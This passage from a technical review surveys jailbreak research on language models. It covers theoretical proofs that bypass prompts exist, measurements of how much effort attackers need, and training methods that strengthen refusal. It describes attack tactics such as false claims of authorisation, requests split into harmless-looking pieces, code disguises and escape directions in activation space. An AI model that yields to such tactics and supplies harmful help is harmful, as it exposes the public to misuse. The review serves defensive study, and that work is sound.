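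Some common protections lengthen the prompt needed to get around them but don't rule it out. If the developer generates n replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the bound grows by ln(n)/β, so choosing from 1,000 replies adds three sentences in the example. Under further assumptions, protective instructions placed before the user's text raise the bound roughly in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies also count as evidence for the good component, so the user has to write enough to outweigh them.

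This argument depends on several assumptions. The bad component must have a weight above zero, and it must stay bad on average after every possible prompt. The two components must also remain distinguishable as the text grows, although Wolf and colleagues can relax this to allow a difference that fades slowly. They also assume that each sentence has a true behaviour score and that nothing changes the model's weights or activations while it runs.

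Their abstract describes the result as covering "any behavior that has a finite probability", within the limits of the framework. Those limits exclude a model that writes a harmful sentence with a probability of one in a million, whatever text precedes it. The behaviour has a finite probability, but no prompt makes it more likely. The theorem does not apply because the model has no persistent bad component. The probability of a run of harmful sentences shrinks by a factor of a million with each added sentence, much faster than it would if a component kept behaving badly.

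Unlike the imaginary model, real models tend to carry on in the manner of the text so far, which is why Llama-2-7B-Chat gave more harmful answers when Qi, Panda and colleagues supplied a harmful opening. But training can make a model more like the imaginary one, as the same researchers showed by training on answers that recover midway. Developers therefore seem able to weaken this tendency, and the theorem gives no guarantee about a model in which they have weakened it enough.

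Wolf and colleagues tested their account on Llama 2 13B chat with two behaviours, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so they substituted a copy of the model trained further on the behaviour. As the chat model read more of the copy's text, its predictions approached the copy's. The researchers estimated the turning point at about three sentences by fitting the data from the first few. The chat model's measured behaviour worsened after a similar number of sentences. A default protective instruction delayed this by about one sentence.

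The experiment supports the mechanism, in which text typical of a behaviour leads the model to produce more of it. It is weaker evidence about refusal, because expressing a disagreeable opinion is quite different from answering a request for dangerous instructions. The theorem is similarly limited, because it guarantees a badly behaved next sentence but not a correct or useful answer to the attacker's request.

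More worryingly, the estimate of β was five times as high in the chat model as in the base model. Safety training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, so that each sentence of a prompt would have a greater effect. In the ratio ln(1/α)/β, a fivefold rise in β would cancel a drop in α from one in 100 to one in ten billion. Wolf and colleagues leave this effect of training as a conjecture, and two behaviours in one model family are too few to settle it.

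They find the result somewhat reassuring, since a better-trained model needs a longer prompt and developers can limit prompt length. But the protection is weak, because the required length grows only logarithmically as α shrinks. If β is 2.3, pushing the turning point beyond 100 sentences requires an α of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses "limit" to mean the best result that any training method could achieve from a given base model and reward, which has no bearing on whether bypass prompts exist.

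### Changing refusal without changing harm

The most recent of the three arguments, from Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, concerns the model's internal computation. They represent a prompt by the vectors that enter the first layer, which makes it a point in a continuous space. They then ask whether a small move from a harmful prompt in this space can weaken refusal without changing the model's detection of harm.

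Let g be the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the tendency to answer, and let U contain the directions that affect how the model reads the harm. The *refusal-escape direction* is the part of g that lies outside U:

r = g − (the projection of g onto U).

Chen and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, a small change that leaves the reading of harm unchanged can affect refusal only by moving along r. If r is zero, no such change affects refusal to that approximation.

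As a linear example, suppose a model's refusal score is 3x + 4y, and only x carries information about harm. Refusal falls fastest in the direction (−3, −4), and removing the harm component leaves the refusal-escape direction (0, −4). A harmful prompt at (2, 1) has a score of 6 + 4 = 10. Moving it along this direction to (2, −1.5) lowers the score to 6 − 6 = 0, but x is still 2, so the model's representation of harm is unchanged. If the score were 3x alone, there would be no refusal-escape direction, and the score could fall only if x did.

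Role-play prompts seem to similarly weaken refusal more than the signal for harm. Chen and colleagues also connect their result to the competing objectives that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described, in which something other than the harm determines whether the model refuses.

### Where escape directions come from

Chen and colleagues trace r to its sources by working backwards from the last layer. At each layer they take the direction that matters for refusal and split it into a part that the reading of harm accounts for and a remainder. If Rₜ is the remainder at layer t, then

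Rₜ = Bₜ + Jₜ*Rₜ₊₁,

where Jₜ* carries a direction back through the layer and Bₜ is new remainder that appears there. Applying this rule from the last layer to the first gives r as an exact sum of contributions.

The remainder already present at the last layer is the *terminal source*. If x and y reach the end of the model unchanged, the example has only this kind of source, because the final decision itself uses y. The Bₜ terms are *leakage sources*. Suppose instead that the final decision uses only u, the quantity that carries harm, with a score of 3u, but an earlier layer computes u as x + 0.5y. Then y has leaked into u. In terms of the input, the score is 3x + 1.5y, so a move along y can still lower it.

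In a transformer, the contributions fall into five groups: leakage from attention, from MLPs, from the rescaling between layers (normalisation), and from the way each layer adds its output to the residual stream, plus the terminal source. Attention and MLPs are flexible enough for training to adjust their contributions. The other three vanish only if the geometry around them satisfies exact conditions, and if a condition fails anywhere in the region the theorem covers, the corresponding contribution is nonzero almost everywhere in that region. Removing r would therefore require attention and MLPs to cancel the other three.

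The theorem gives conditions under which this is impossible. Like Mishra, Khashabi and Liu's proof about steering, it assumes that the relevant functions are real-analytic, here on a connected region that contains both harmful and harmless inputs. If two analytic functions agree on even a small patch of such a region, they agree on all of it. So if attention and MLPs exactly cancel r around harmful prompts, their behavior around harmless prompts is fixed too. If useful answers to harmless prompts require different behavior there, no setting of the weights can do both.

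The result depends on the word "exactly". For example, no analytic function can equal 0 between 1 and 2 and equal 1 between 5 and 6, because an analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere. But the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−10(x − 3.5))) is analytic and stays within one millionth of the required values on both intervals. Similarly, the theorem rules out eliminating r completely but not making it very small. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that suppressing r below some threshold may be enough in practice.

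They also do not prove that the two demands differ in any particular model, which is why they call the trade-off conditional. The demand on the harmless side is probably too strict as well. It requires attention and MLPs to produce one specified pattern of internal activity, but many different computations could give equally good answers.

An escape direction does not guarantee a bypass either, because the available prompts may not reach far enough in that direction. Suppose the model in the example refuses whenever the score is above 5, and no text can bring y below zero. A prompt with x = 2 then always scores at least 6, so the model refuses it even though r is as large as before.

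Real prompts leave less room than this, because text can produce only isolated points in the continuous space. The point (2, −1.5) might not correspond to any prompt. If the nearest available point were (2, 0), the score would be 6 and the model would still refuse.

### What the experiments add

Chen and colleagues tested their method on five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, using five published methods for making bypass prompts. For each combination of model and bypass method, they collected 100 pairs of a harmful request that the model refused and a bypass version that it answered, for a total of 2,500 pairs. They lined up the tokens of the two versions, filled the gaps with vectors of zeros, and moved in a straight line from one to the other.

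They report that r was zero for the original requests and much larger once the placeholders were added. The zero follows from their definitions. They had no independent measure of how a model detects harm, so they assumed that refusal of the plain request depends only on harm, and defined the harm direction as whatever direction affected refusal there. Subtracting that direction from itself gives zero. The placeholders add positions that the harm direction does not cover, so r becomes nonzero if the model's answer depends at all on what is in those positions. Almost any language model would therefore show the same change.

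Their second result has the same weakness. Along the line from the refused prompt to the answered one, r accounted for nearly all the local change in behaviour, with a ratio close to 1 across models and methods. Three of the five methods keep the original request and add text around it. For these, the line changes only the added positions, where the harm direction is zero by definition, so the ratio should be 1 whatever the model does. The other two rewrite the request and provide a better test, but the harm direction is only one among many thousands, so most rewrites would probably move the prompt very little along it.

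The distance at which the model stopped refusing is more informative. In many pairs this happened in the first half of the line, often within the first 5 per cent. Such early changes were common in the two Qwen3 models, while the Llama and Gemma models typically changed between 20 and 60 per cent of the way along. Refusal in the Qwen3 models may therefore be easier to disturb near a harmful request. However, the points along the line are blends of vectors that match no real text, and the researchers counted any reply that their judge did not mark as a refusal as compliance, which would include nonsense.

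Of the sources of r, the terminal source contributed most consistently to the shift towards answering. Chen and colleagues infer that the last step of the decision depends on much besides harm. But they had no independent measure of harm, so part of this contribution may reflect harm that their single direction missed. For future work, they propose using separately trained probes and comparing successful bypass prompts with failed attempts and harmless rewrites. The harmfulness direction that Zhao, Huang and colleagues found would be an obvious candidate for such a probe.

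### Existence and discovery

Even a proof that every real model has a bypass would not show that anyone could find one. Every encrypted file has a key that opens it, but the file is secure if finding that key takes too much computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. If one in 10³⁰ of them bypassed refusal, 10⁷⁰ prompts would work, but someone trying a billion random prompts a second would need about 30 trillion years, on average, to find the first.

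People find bypass prompts far more easily than that because they do not search at random. The argument from gated circuits includes no estimate of how much guidance they have. Wolf and colleagues come closer to one by proving, with an added assumption about how much the likelihood ratio varies, that most sufficiently long texts from the bad component would work as bypass prompts. An attacker who could sample from that component would therefore hardly need to search. But real attackers have at best an imitation of it, and the theorem does not establish how good the imitation must be.

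An escape direction is another kind of guidance because it shows which small changes weaken refusal. An attacker needs the model's weights to use it directly, and still has to find text that moves the prompt in that direction. Shrinking the direction's effect would make each step along it less useful. In the linear example, cutting the weight on y from 4 to 0.04 means that y has to fall by 250 instead of 2.5 to lower the score by 10. The escape direction still exists, as the theorem requires, but a prompt would have to move 100 times as far along it, possibly farther than any text could move it.

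## How much effort it takes to find a bypass prompt

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), any model built on deep learning probably has some prompts that bypass refusal across many requests. The company aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them. Published figures on this effort are hard to compare, partly because they are based on different definitions of success.

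### Four kinds of success

Getting a model to answer a single harmful request takes the least effort, because the attacker can fit the prompt to that request and needs it to work only once. A *universal* bypass prompt works on many harmful requests to the same model. It usually takes longer to find, but the attacker can then reuse it on other requests with almost no extra effort.

A bypass prompt *transfers* if it also works on models other than the one the attacker developed it on. Attacks can take much less effort when prompts transfer. Anyone can test prompts on a downloaded model as often as they like, without a company noticing, and then try only the best ones on a commercial service.

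An answer that contains no refusal can still be useless to the attacker because it is wrong or too vague to follow. OpenAI's outside testers therefore check first whether a prompt gets the model to do something the company's policies forbid, and then how much worse the model performs under that prompt. For cybersecurity, they use ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. In OpenAI's own tests on ExploitBench, bypass prompts from earlier reports produced no qualifying exploits.

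Companies and attackers do not always agree on what counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026, a hacker claimed to have bypassed Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, but Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it is working with others in the industry on a common rating system.

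### Why repeated attempts pay

If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, an attacker has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and a 99 per cent chance in 5,000. If the developer cuts p to 0.0001, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance, which may take little effort if a program writes and sends the prompts. One of OpenAI's tests accounts for this by passing a model only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts.

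Real attempts are not independent, because two prompts built on the same idea tend to fail for the same reason. The hundredth variation may therefore add very little to the chance of success. Sending an identical prompt again adds nothing if the model always picks its most likely next word.

Attackers can also learn from failed attempts, which makes later ones more likely to succeed. Cisco tested 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI by spreading harmful requests over several turns of a conversation. *Cisco Research Shows Frontier AI Models Failing Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Bondarev, 2026) reports success rates of up to 88 per cent. On a deployed system, though, every attempt risks attracting attention, and OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help.

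Requests also differ in difficulty, which changes the curve even if the attempts on each request are independent. The table shows the percentage of requests an attacker would get answered in three invented cases, each with an average success probability of 0.001 per attempt.

| Attempts per request | Every request at 0.001 | Requests spread evenly from 0 to 0.002 | Half at 0.002, half at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
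| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 63.2 | 56.8 | 43.2 |
| 5,000 | 99.3 | 90.0 | 50.0 |
| 50,000 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 50.0 |

Early attempts succeed mostly on the easy requests, so later attempts face the hard ones that remain. For a given average success rate, variation between requests therefore lowers the share of requests for which repeated attempts can find a bypass. Reaching 99 per cent takes about ten times as many attempts in the second case as in the first, and it is impossible in the third.

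The three cases are almost identical after 100 attempts, so a test that stops there cannot show what a persistent attacker would achieve. Extending its results with the simple formula could greatly overstate the danger, or understate it if the attacker learns from failures.

### How long experts need

The best public figures on human effort are in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had found a universal bypass for every system it had tested. The bypassed systems answered nearly as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

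In tests on biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal bypass for one leading model. For another, released six months later, it took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. This is real progress, but the comparison covers only two models. The first expert could use a publicly known weakness, while the second attack required a new method, so part of the difference is between looking up an attack and inventing one. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

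These times do not measure the safety pathway alone, because the companies had also added separate filters, some of which cover only certain subjects. Davies, who works at the institute, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that bypassing a model took about 5 hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies also reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to bypass than closed ones.

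More capable models were not much harder to attack. Scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, explained less than 10 per cent of the variance in how well models resisted attacks from a public competition (R² = 0.097). The UK AI Security Institute attributes differences in robustness mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

### Old attacks on new models

OpenAI's results from September 2026 come closer to measuring the model's own refusal, because the company ran these tests without its production filters. It used a fixed set of bypass prompts that other AI models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which each model refused to give unsafe help.

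| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8 | 73.8 | 85.8 | 97.3 |
| Biology, severe risk | 10.3 | 73.0 | 81.3 | 98.2 |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6 | 77.0 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| Violence, severe | 48.3 | 89.3 | 90.5 | 98.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 91.5 |

The prompts were written to beat the older models, so the gap between generations looks larger than it would on a neutral set. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so the newer models still faced unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI adds that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse more.

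Even Astra failed on 8.5 per cent of the cybersecurity prompts. If those failures were independent, an attacker who tried 20 such prompts would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The failures probably cluster on certain requests or methods, so the true chance could be well below that.

Testing with a fixed set of prompts also doesn't measure how hard it is to find a new bypass prompt. To test this, OpenAI ran automated searches against Astra with its filters on. One part of the work used about 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, counting only the time Astra spent answering. The searches found new bypass prompts that got help with developing exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. OpenAI does not say how many prompts the searches found, so readers cannot work out from these figures how much computing it takes to find one.

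OpenAI's searchers also had the advantage of being able to read the model's chain of thought and the internal policies behind its filters, which outsiders can't do. Four private testing organisations, which could see when each filter blocked them, found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria. All this suggests that finding a bypass for Astra takes a lot of effort but is possible for someone with enough resources.

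### Transfer between models

In the same table, prompts written for earlier GPT models still worked on GPT-6 Luna for about a quarter of the biology requests, but on Astra for less than 3 per cent. A bypass prompt can therefore keep working on a later model, though training can stop most of them from doing so. These models all come from one company, so the results give little evidence about whether prompts transfer between different developers' models.

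Some bypass prompts found on small open-weight models have worked directly on frontier systems. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 podcast with Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University and the testing company Gray Swan AI, covers such prompts. They show that transfer from small models to large ones is possible, but not how often it happens.

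A prompt may transfer between two models with different internal circuits if their safety training left out the same kinds of request, which is the mismatched generalisation that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described. If so, a prompt that exploits a weakness found by studying one model's internals might transfer poorly, while one that exploits gaps in shared training data might transfer well. Comparing the two kinds of prompt on the same set of models would test this.

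### What real attackers typed

Real attackers often don't have to search for a bypass prompt. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), by Cisco's threat research group Talos, analyses prompt logs that attackers left behind while using AI for hacking, spam and other operations. Most of the time, the attackers said that they had permission or owned the equipment, and the model complied. Some also split a risky job into pieces that looked harmless on their own. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or tricks.

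Talos does not report how often these methods worked. Its logs come from people who made mistakes, so more careful attackers may be missing from them. The finding still shows that the hours experts spend finding a bypass are a poor guide to how much effort an ordinary attacker needs.

False claims about who is asking may work especially well in cybersecurity, because a professional tester and a criminal can make exactly the same request, and the model usually cannot check which of them is making it. When a false claim succeeds, the model may still connect harm with refusal but fail to detect the harm, which depends on facts that are not in the prompt.

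Newer models are not always harder to bypass. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, and gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity bypass for Fable 5.1, which has more safeguards. Since the two versions share their weights, Fable's extra filters probably account for much of that result.

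In one of the cases that Cisco Talos describes, the model also began to push back too late, after it had built the basic tools for overwhelming websites with traffic. In another, the attacker gave up on a model that refused and switched to one without safeguards, which completed the task. This limits how much work strong refusals can add for attackers, who don't have to spend 7 hours on a well-defended model if an unprotected one is good enough for the job.

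### Whether internal structure predicts the effort

If refusal depends on a narrow pathway, bypass prompts might be easy to find, because a prompt would have to disturb only a few components. A result from Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, seems to support this. Across 13 models, one measure of how narrowly a model routes its safety decision explained 81 per cent of the variance in how vulnerable its safety behaviour was to a small, targeted change. Unit 42 proposes the measure as a "safety fragility score", which would let security teams compare models without attacking them first.

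Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, derived the figure from two internal measurements. The first is a ratio. Let d be the direction that favours refusal words such as "Sorry" over compliance words such as "Sure". Let h be the residual stream that enters the last layer, and let m be the output that the layer's MLP adds to it. The ratio is

|d · m| / |d · h|.

If the incoming stream favours refusal by 10 and the MLP adds 5.7, the ratio is 0.57, which is the value for Qwen3-4B. A high ratio means the model still computes much of its decision in the last layer.

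For the second measurement, the researchers removed the 50 MLP neurons that their method ranked as most important for refusal and recorded how far the model's preference for refusal words fell. In Qwen3-4B, which has 350,208 MLP neurons, it fell by 61 per cent. The R² of 0.81 describes how well the ratio predicts this fall. "Fragility" here therefore means sensitivity to an internal edit, and the comparison included no bypass prompts.

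The ratio also predicts the effect of edits less reliably than the R² of 0.81 suggests. Llama-3.2-3B had a ratio of 0.62 and Gemma-3-4B had a ratio of only 0.20, yet the edit produced the same 39 per cent fall in both. Even if the 13 models were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for R² would run from about 0.48 to 0.94. The models come from only four families, so the real uncertainty is greater.

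The formula for the ratio counts only the MLP's output, but Liu and colleagues later describe the ratio as covering the last layer's total contribution. They report that an MLP-only version explained just 52 per cent of the variance.

A small fall in the preference for refusal may also mean that the method removed the wrong neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 50 neurons chosen in a different way reduced the preference by 43 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for Liu and colleagues' own method. Some models may depend more on attention. Liu and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues (2025), who raised attack success on Llama 2 from 4 to 64 per cent by removing a single attention head. Such a model could appear robust on a score based on MLP neurons.

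The edit also did not make Qwen3-4B very harmful. It changed the type of reply for 80 per cent of 520 harmful requests, but only three replies gave harmful help, all with disclaimers. In 57 per cent of cases, the model replaced its stock refusal with a warning that the act was illegal or unethical. In a smaller test from the same study, 12 of 14 refusals turned into compliance, but that test covered only the first 60 tokens of each reply. The larger test is better evidence of whether an attacker would get anything useful, and it suggests that the 50 neurons mostly control how the model words its refusal.

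One experiment connects these neurons to prompts. The researchers weakened the model's preference for refusal words by making small changes to the text of harmful requests. When they then reset the 50 neurons to their values on the unchanged requests, the preference fully returned. The changed text must therefore have acted largely through those neurons. But the researchers had chosen the neurons partly because they responded to this kind of change, and the test measured preferences between words in one model. The experiment does not show that such prompts are easy to find or that they lead to useful answers.

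Researchers would have to measure structure and search effort in the same models to test the link properly. They would turn off any separate filters, run the same search on the same requests for each model, and count the attempts needed to get a useful answer. The ratio would then have to predict this count in new models better than simpler facts do, such as which company trained the model.

Little of this evidence exists. Qwen3-4B was more sensitive to the edit than the small Llama and Gemma models, which fits Chen, Liu and Cao's finding that refusal was easier to disturb in Qwen3 models. But the two results cover only three model families, and neither study measured how hard it was to find a bypass prompt. Arditi and colleagues' suffix suppressed a narrow signal in one small model, but that doesn't show that narrower signals make bypass prompts easier to find.

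Evidence also suggests that edits are a poor substitute for attacks. In Mishra, Khashabi and Liu's experiments, steering still worked on a model that resisted a prompt-based attack, so that model would have scored as fragile on a measure based on steering. A single score for a model also couldn't explain why the system Davies describes took 5 hours to bypass on one subject and 10 minutes on others.

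An experiment that changed the pathway would be more convincing than any correlation. Researchers could train two copies of a model to refuse the same requests equally often, but spread refusal over more components in one copy. If the same search for bypass prompts took many more attempts on that copy, that would show the narrow pathway is one reason such prompts are easy to find.

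## Attempts to strengthen the pathway

If bypass prompts are easy to find because the safety pathway is weak, strengthening the pathway should make them harder to find. Researchers have tried to strengthen it in several ways, and their results also test this explanation. A fall in attack success is weak support by itself, because attacks would also succeed less often on a model that refuses almost everything. A change may also block the prompts its designers used but do little against new ones.

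### Early methods that disturb internal states

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a form of safety training that disturbs the model's internal vectors while it learns to refuse. Let f(x) be the residual stream that a request x produces partway through the model, and let g be the layers that follow. The method searches for a disturbance δ, up to a fixed size, that makes a harmful answer as likely as possible. It then adjusts the weights to reduce

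L(g(f(x) + δ), y),

where y is a safe answer and L measures how improbable the model finds it. Bypass prompts also work by changing internal vectors, so a model that refuses despite the worst such changes should resist prompts its developers have never seen. Training of this kind did stop the one prompt-based attack that Mishra, Khashabi and Liu tried.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes a method that, instead of relying on refusal, trains the model so that vectors representing harmful content become roughly perpendicular to their usual direction. Later layers then receive little usable information, so a harmful answer should break down even after it has begun.

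Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, got past circuit breakers every time by altering the numerical vectors that represent the input tokens. Users of a chat service cannot do that, but tests with ordinary bypass prompts also gave uneven results. In *HARC*'s tests, circuit breakers cut average attack success from 43.0 to 12.0 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 63.2 to 50.9 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, tested a single weakness and found a similar split, with attack success falling from 42 per cent to zero in Llama but only from 51 to 47 per cent in Qwen. The Llama model also refused 84.8 per cent of a set of difficult harmless requests, up from 28.9 per cent. Both groups were comparing circuit breakers with their own methods, so they may have tuned the circuit breakers less carefully.

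### Coupling harm and refusal

*HARC*, from July 2026, targets the gap between recognising harm and refusing. In Llama-3.1-8B, role-play prompts weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place, while requests disguised as computer code weakened both. Requests reworded by another model suppressed the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal signal, and Llama answered them anyway. This result does not fit a simple pathway in which a strong refusal signal produces a refusal. Once Llama was writing a harmful answer, the harmfulness signal returned, though it stayed weaker for the code prompts.

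The repair trains the model to show both signals on every harmful request. Let a be the cosine between the vector at the last token of the request and the harmfulness direction. Let b be the cosine between the vector at the assistant-start tokens and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, training reduces

max(0, m − a) + max(0, m − b),

where m is a target level. If m is 0.5, a request with a = 0.6 and b = 0.1 gives a loss of 0 + 0.4, so training raises only the refusal signal. For a harmless request, any value of a or b above zero adds to the loss. The method applies the same rule to the average vector over the first 32 tokens of the answer, so that harm the model notices late can still lead to refusal. It also trains on written refusals and penalises changes to the model's answers to harmless requests.

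The table compares this with training on the same requests using written refusals alone. Attack success is measured on prompts based on JailbreakBench, and over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | Average attack success | Attack success, code disguise | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 43.0 | 35.0 | 10.9 |
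| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals alone | 15.7 | 45.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2 | 29.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 63.2 | 41.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Refusals alone | 25.7 | 50.5 | 33.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3 | 34.0 | 2.6 |

Attack success and over-refusal both fell, which is a good result, but it is less clear that coupling caused the improvement. The formula raises the two signals separately and has no term that makes one depend on the other. The penalty for changing harmless answers, which the comparison training lacked, could also explain much of the low over-refusal.

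Code disguises remained the hardest to block. In Llama-3.1-70B, the repair cut their success rate from 68.8 to 24.2 per cent and brought the other three kinds of prompt below 1 per cent. The researchers argue that code disguises produce vectors nearly perpendicular to both directions, which leaves the training little to amplify. The formula does not support this, since a cosine responds most to a small rotation when two vectors are perpendicular. A likelier reason is that the training requests did not include such disguises. Either way, a stronger link from harm to refusal cannot help much when the model barely detects the harm, as with the puzzle that got past Claude 3.5 Haiku.

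Someone with the model's weights can undo the repair by training it on about 160 harmful examples.

### Confining safety training to one circuit

In *SafeEvo*, Yu and colleagues used the refusal circuits they had found in Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B to decide which neurons to train. If W is a weight matrix and BA is the change that training would normally make to it, the new matrix is

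W′ = W + MBA.

M is the circuit's mask, so training changes only the circuit's neurons, which make up less than 1 per cent of the neurons in the MLPs. Yu and colleagues hoped this would avoid changing neurons that the model needs for other tasks.

They compared this with training the whole model and with training the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks on HarmBench and of over-refusals on XSTest after training on written refusals.

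| Neurons trained | Llama attack success | Llama over-refusal | Qwen attack success | Qwen over-refusal | Mistral attack success | Mistral over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 0.8 | 34.0 | 5.2 | 39.6 | 0.8 |
| Whole model | 17.0 | 18.8 | 0.6 | 28.4 | 0.6 | 7.6 |
| Random set | 18.9 | 2.8 | 20.8 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 5.2 |
| Refusal circuit | 5.7 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 5.6 |

The random set kept over-refusal about as low as the circuit did, so the low over-refusal comes mostly from changing few neurons. The choice of neurons mattered more for attack success. Over four training runs in Llama, attack success averaged 5.5 per cent with the circuit and 20.3 per cent with the random set. The gaps were smaller in the other two models. Results were less consistent when the models were trained on pairs of better and worse answers. In Qwen, all three choices of neurons then brought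 attack success on HarmBench to zero, and the circuit led to more over-refusal than the random set (17.6 against 8.0 per cent).

XSTest also contains unsafe requests that resemble its harmless ones. Llama gave harmful answers to 64.5 per cent of these before training on written refusals. This fell to 62.0 per cent with circuit training and 50.5 per cent with whole-model training. Qwen and Mistral also did worse with circuit training than with whole-model training. The low over-refusal may therefore arise partly because models are less cautious about borderline requests, both harmless and unsafe, after circuit training than after whole-model training.

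All these tests used plain harmful requests. They support the claim that the circuit is a good place to teach refusal, but they do not show that bypass prompts became harder to find. Training so few neurons could even make the pathway narrower.

### Rescaling the heads behind one weakness

Park and colleagues tried to fix one known weakness, in which models refuse a harmful request but answer it after a small grammatical change. They built circuits for requests where the change worked and for requests that the model refused in both forms, then identified the attention heads that appeared only in the first set of circuits. Switching off these heads lowered the attack's success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points in four models, while switching off random heads lowered it by 1 or 2.

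The researchers gave each number in the heads' outputs its own multiplier, instead of removing the heads, and trained only the multipliers to produce refusals. With the multipliers in place, they trained the rest of the model to refuse, and then removed the multipliers. They wanted the model to learn a way of refusing that did not depend on the weak heads.

The table gives the attack success rate for the grammatical change and the over-refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Both rates are in per cent.

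| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 8 | 28.9 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 | 8 | 12.9 | 70.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 | 19 | 70.5 | 88.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28 | 9 | 43.5 | 69.2 |

The method more than doubled over-refusal in Llama and raised it more than fivefold in Qwen, although Park and colleagues describe it as minimising over-refusal. Ordinary refusal training would probably have raised over-refusal more. They tried that training with two mixtures of refusals and normal conversation, and a straight line between the two results suggests that reaching the same attack success would have meant over-refusal of about 72 per cent in Llama, 88 per cent in Qwen and 89 per cent in OLMo. Knowing which heads to adjust therefore seems to have helped in three of the four models.

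The repaired Llama model also resisted prompts it had not trained on. Optimised suffixes succeeded 1 per cent of the time, down from 15, and another kind of disguise succeeded 15 per cent of the time, down from 30. These results are only moderate evidence of a better pathway, because a model that refuses two-thirds of difficult harmless requests would probably refuse more bypass prompts of any kind. The internal changes are more specific evidence. Most of the original heads no longer appeared in the circuit for successful bypasses, yet a probe could still read the grammatical form from them, in some cases slightly better than before. The heads apparently still detected the grammatical change but had less influence on whether the model complied.

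### Training that reroutes inputs

Some large models use a *mixture of experts*, in which each layer has many separate MLPs (the experts) and a small *router* chooses a few of them for each token. OLMoE, for example, has 64 experts in each layer and uses eight for each token. Safety training can make such a model refuse by changing the experts or by sending harmful requests to different ones. If training changes only the routing, the original experts remain as unsafe as before, and a new prompt might reach them.

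In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in OLMoE. They trained the full model to refuse, then ran it on each bypass prompt with the routing from before that training. They repeated the test with their own repair, which trains selected experts directly. The table shows the percentage of safe replies.

| Kind of bypass prompt | Untrained | Full training | Full training, old routing | Expert repair | Expert repair, old routing |
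|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled text | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| Layered fiction | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Persuasion | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

Much of the safety from full training disappeared under the old routing, so it depended on where the router sent the prompts. Replies were still safer than the untrained model's, so full training had partly changed the experts too. The comparison somewhat favours the repair, because Liang and colleagues kept the router fixed while they trained the experts, which therefore learned to refuse under nearly the same routing that the test imposed.

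To choose experts, they compared how often each one was active on successful bypass prompts and on plain versions of the same requests:

Δ = P(active | bypass prompt) − P(active | plain request).

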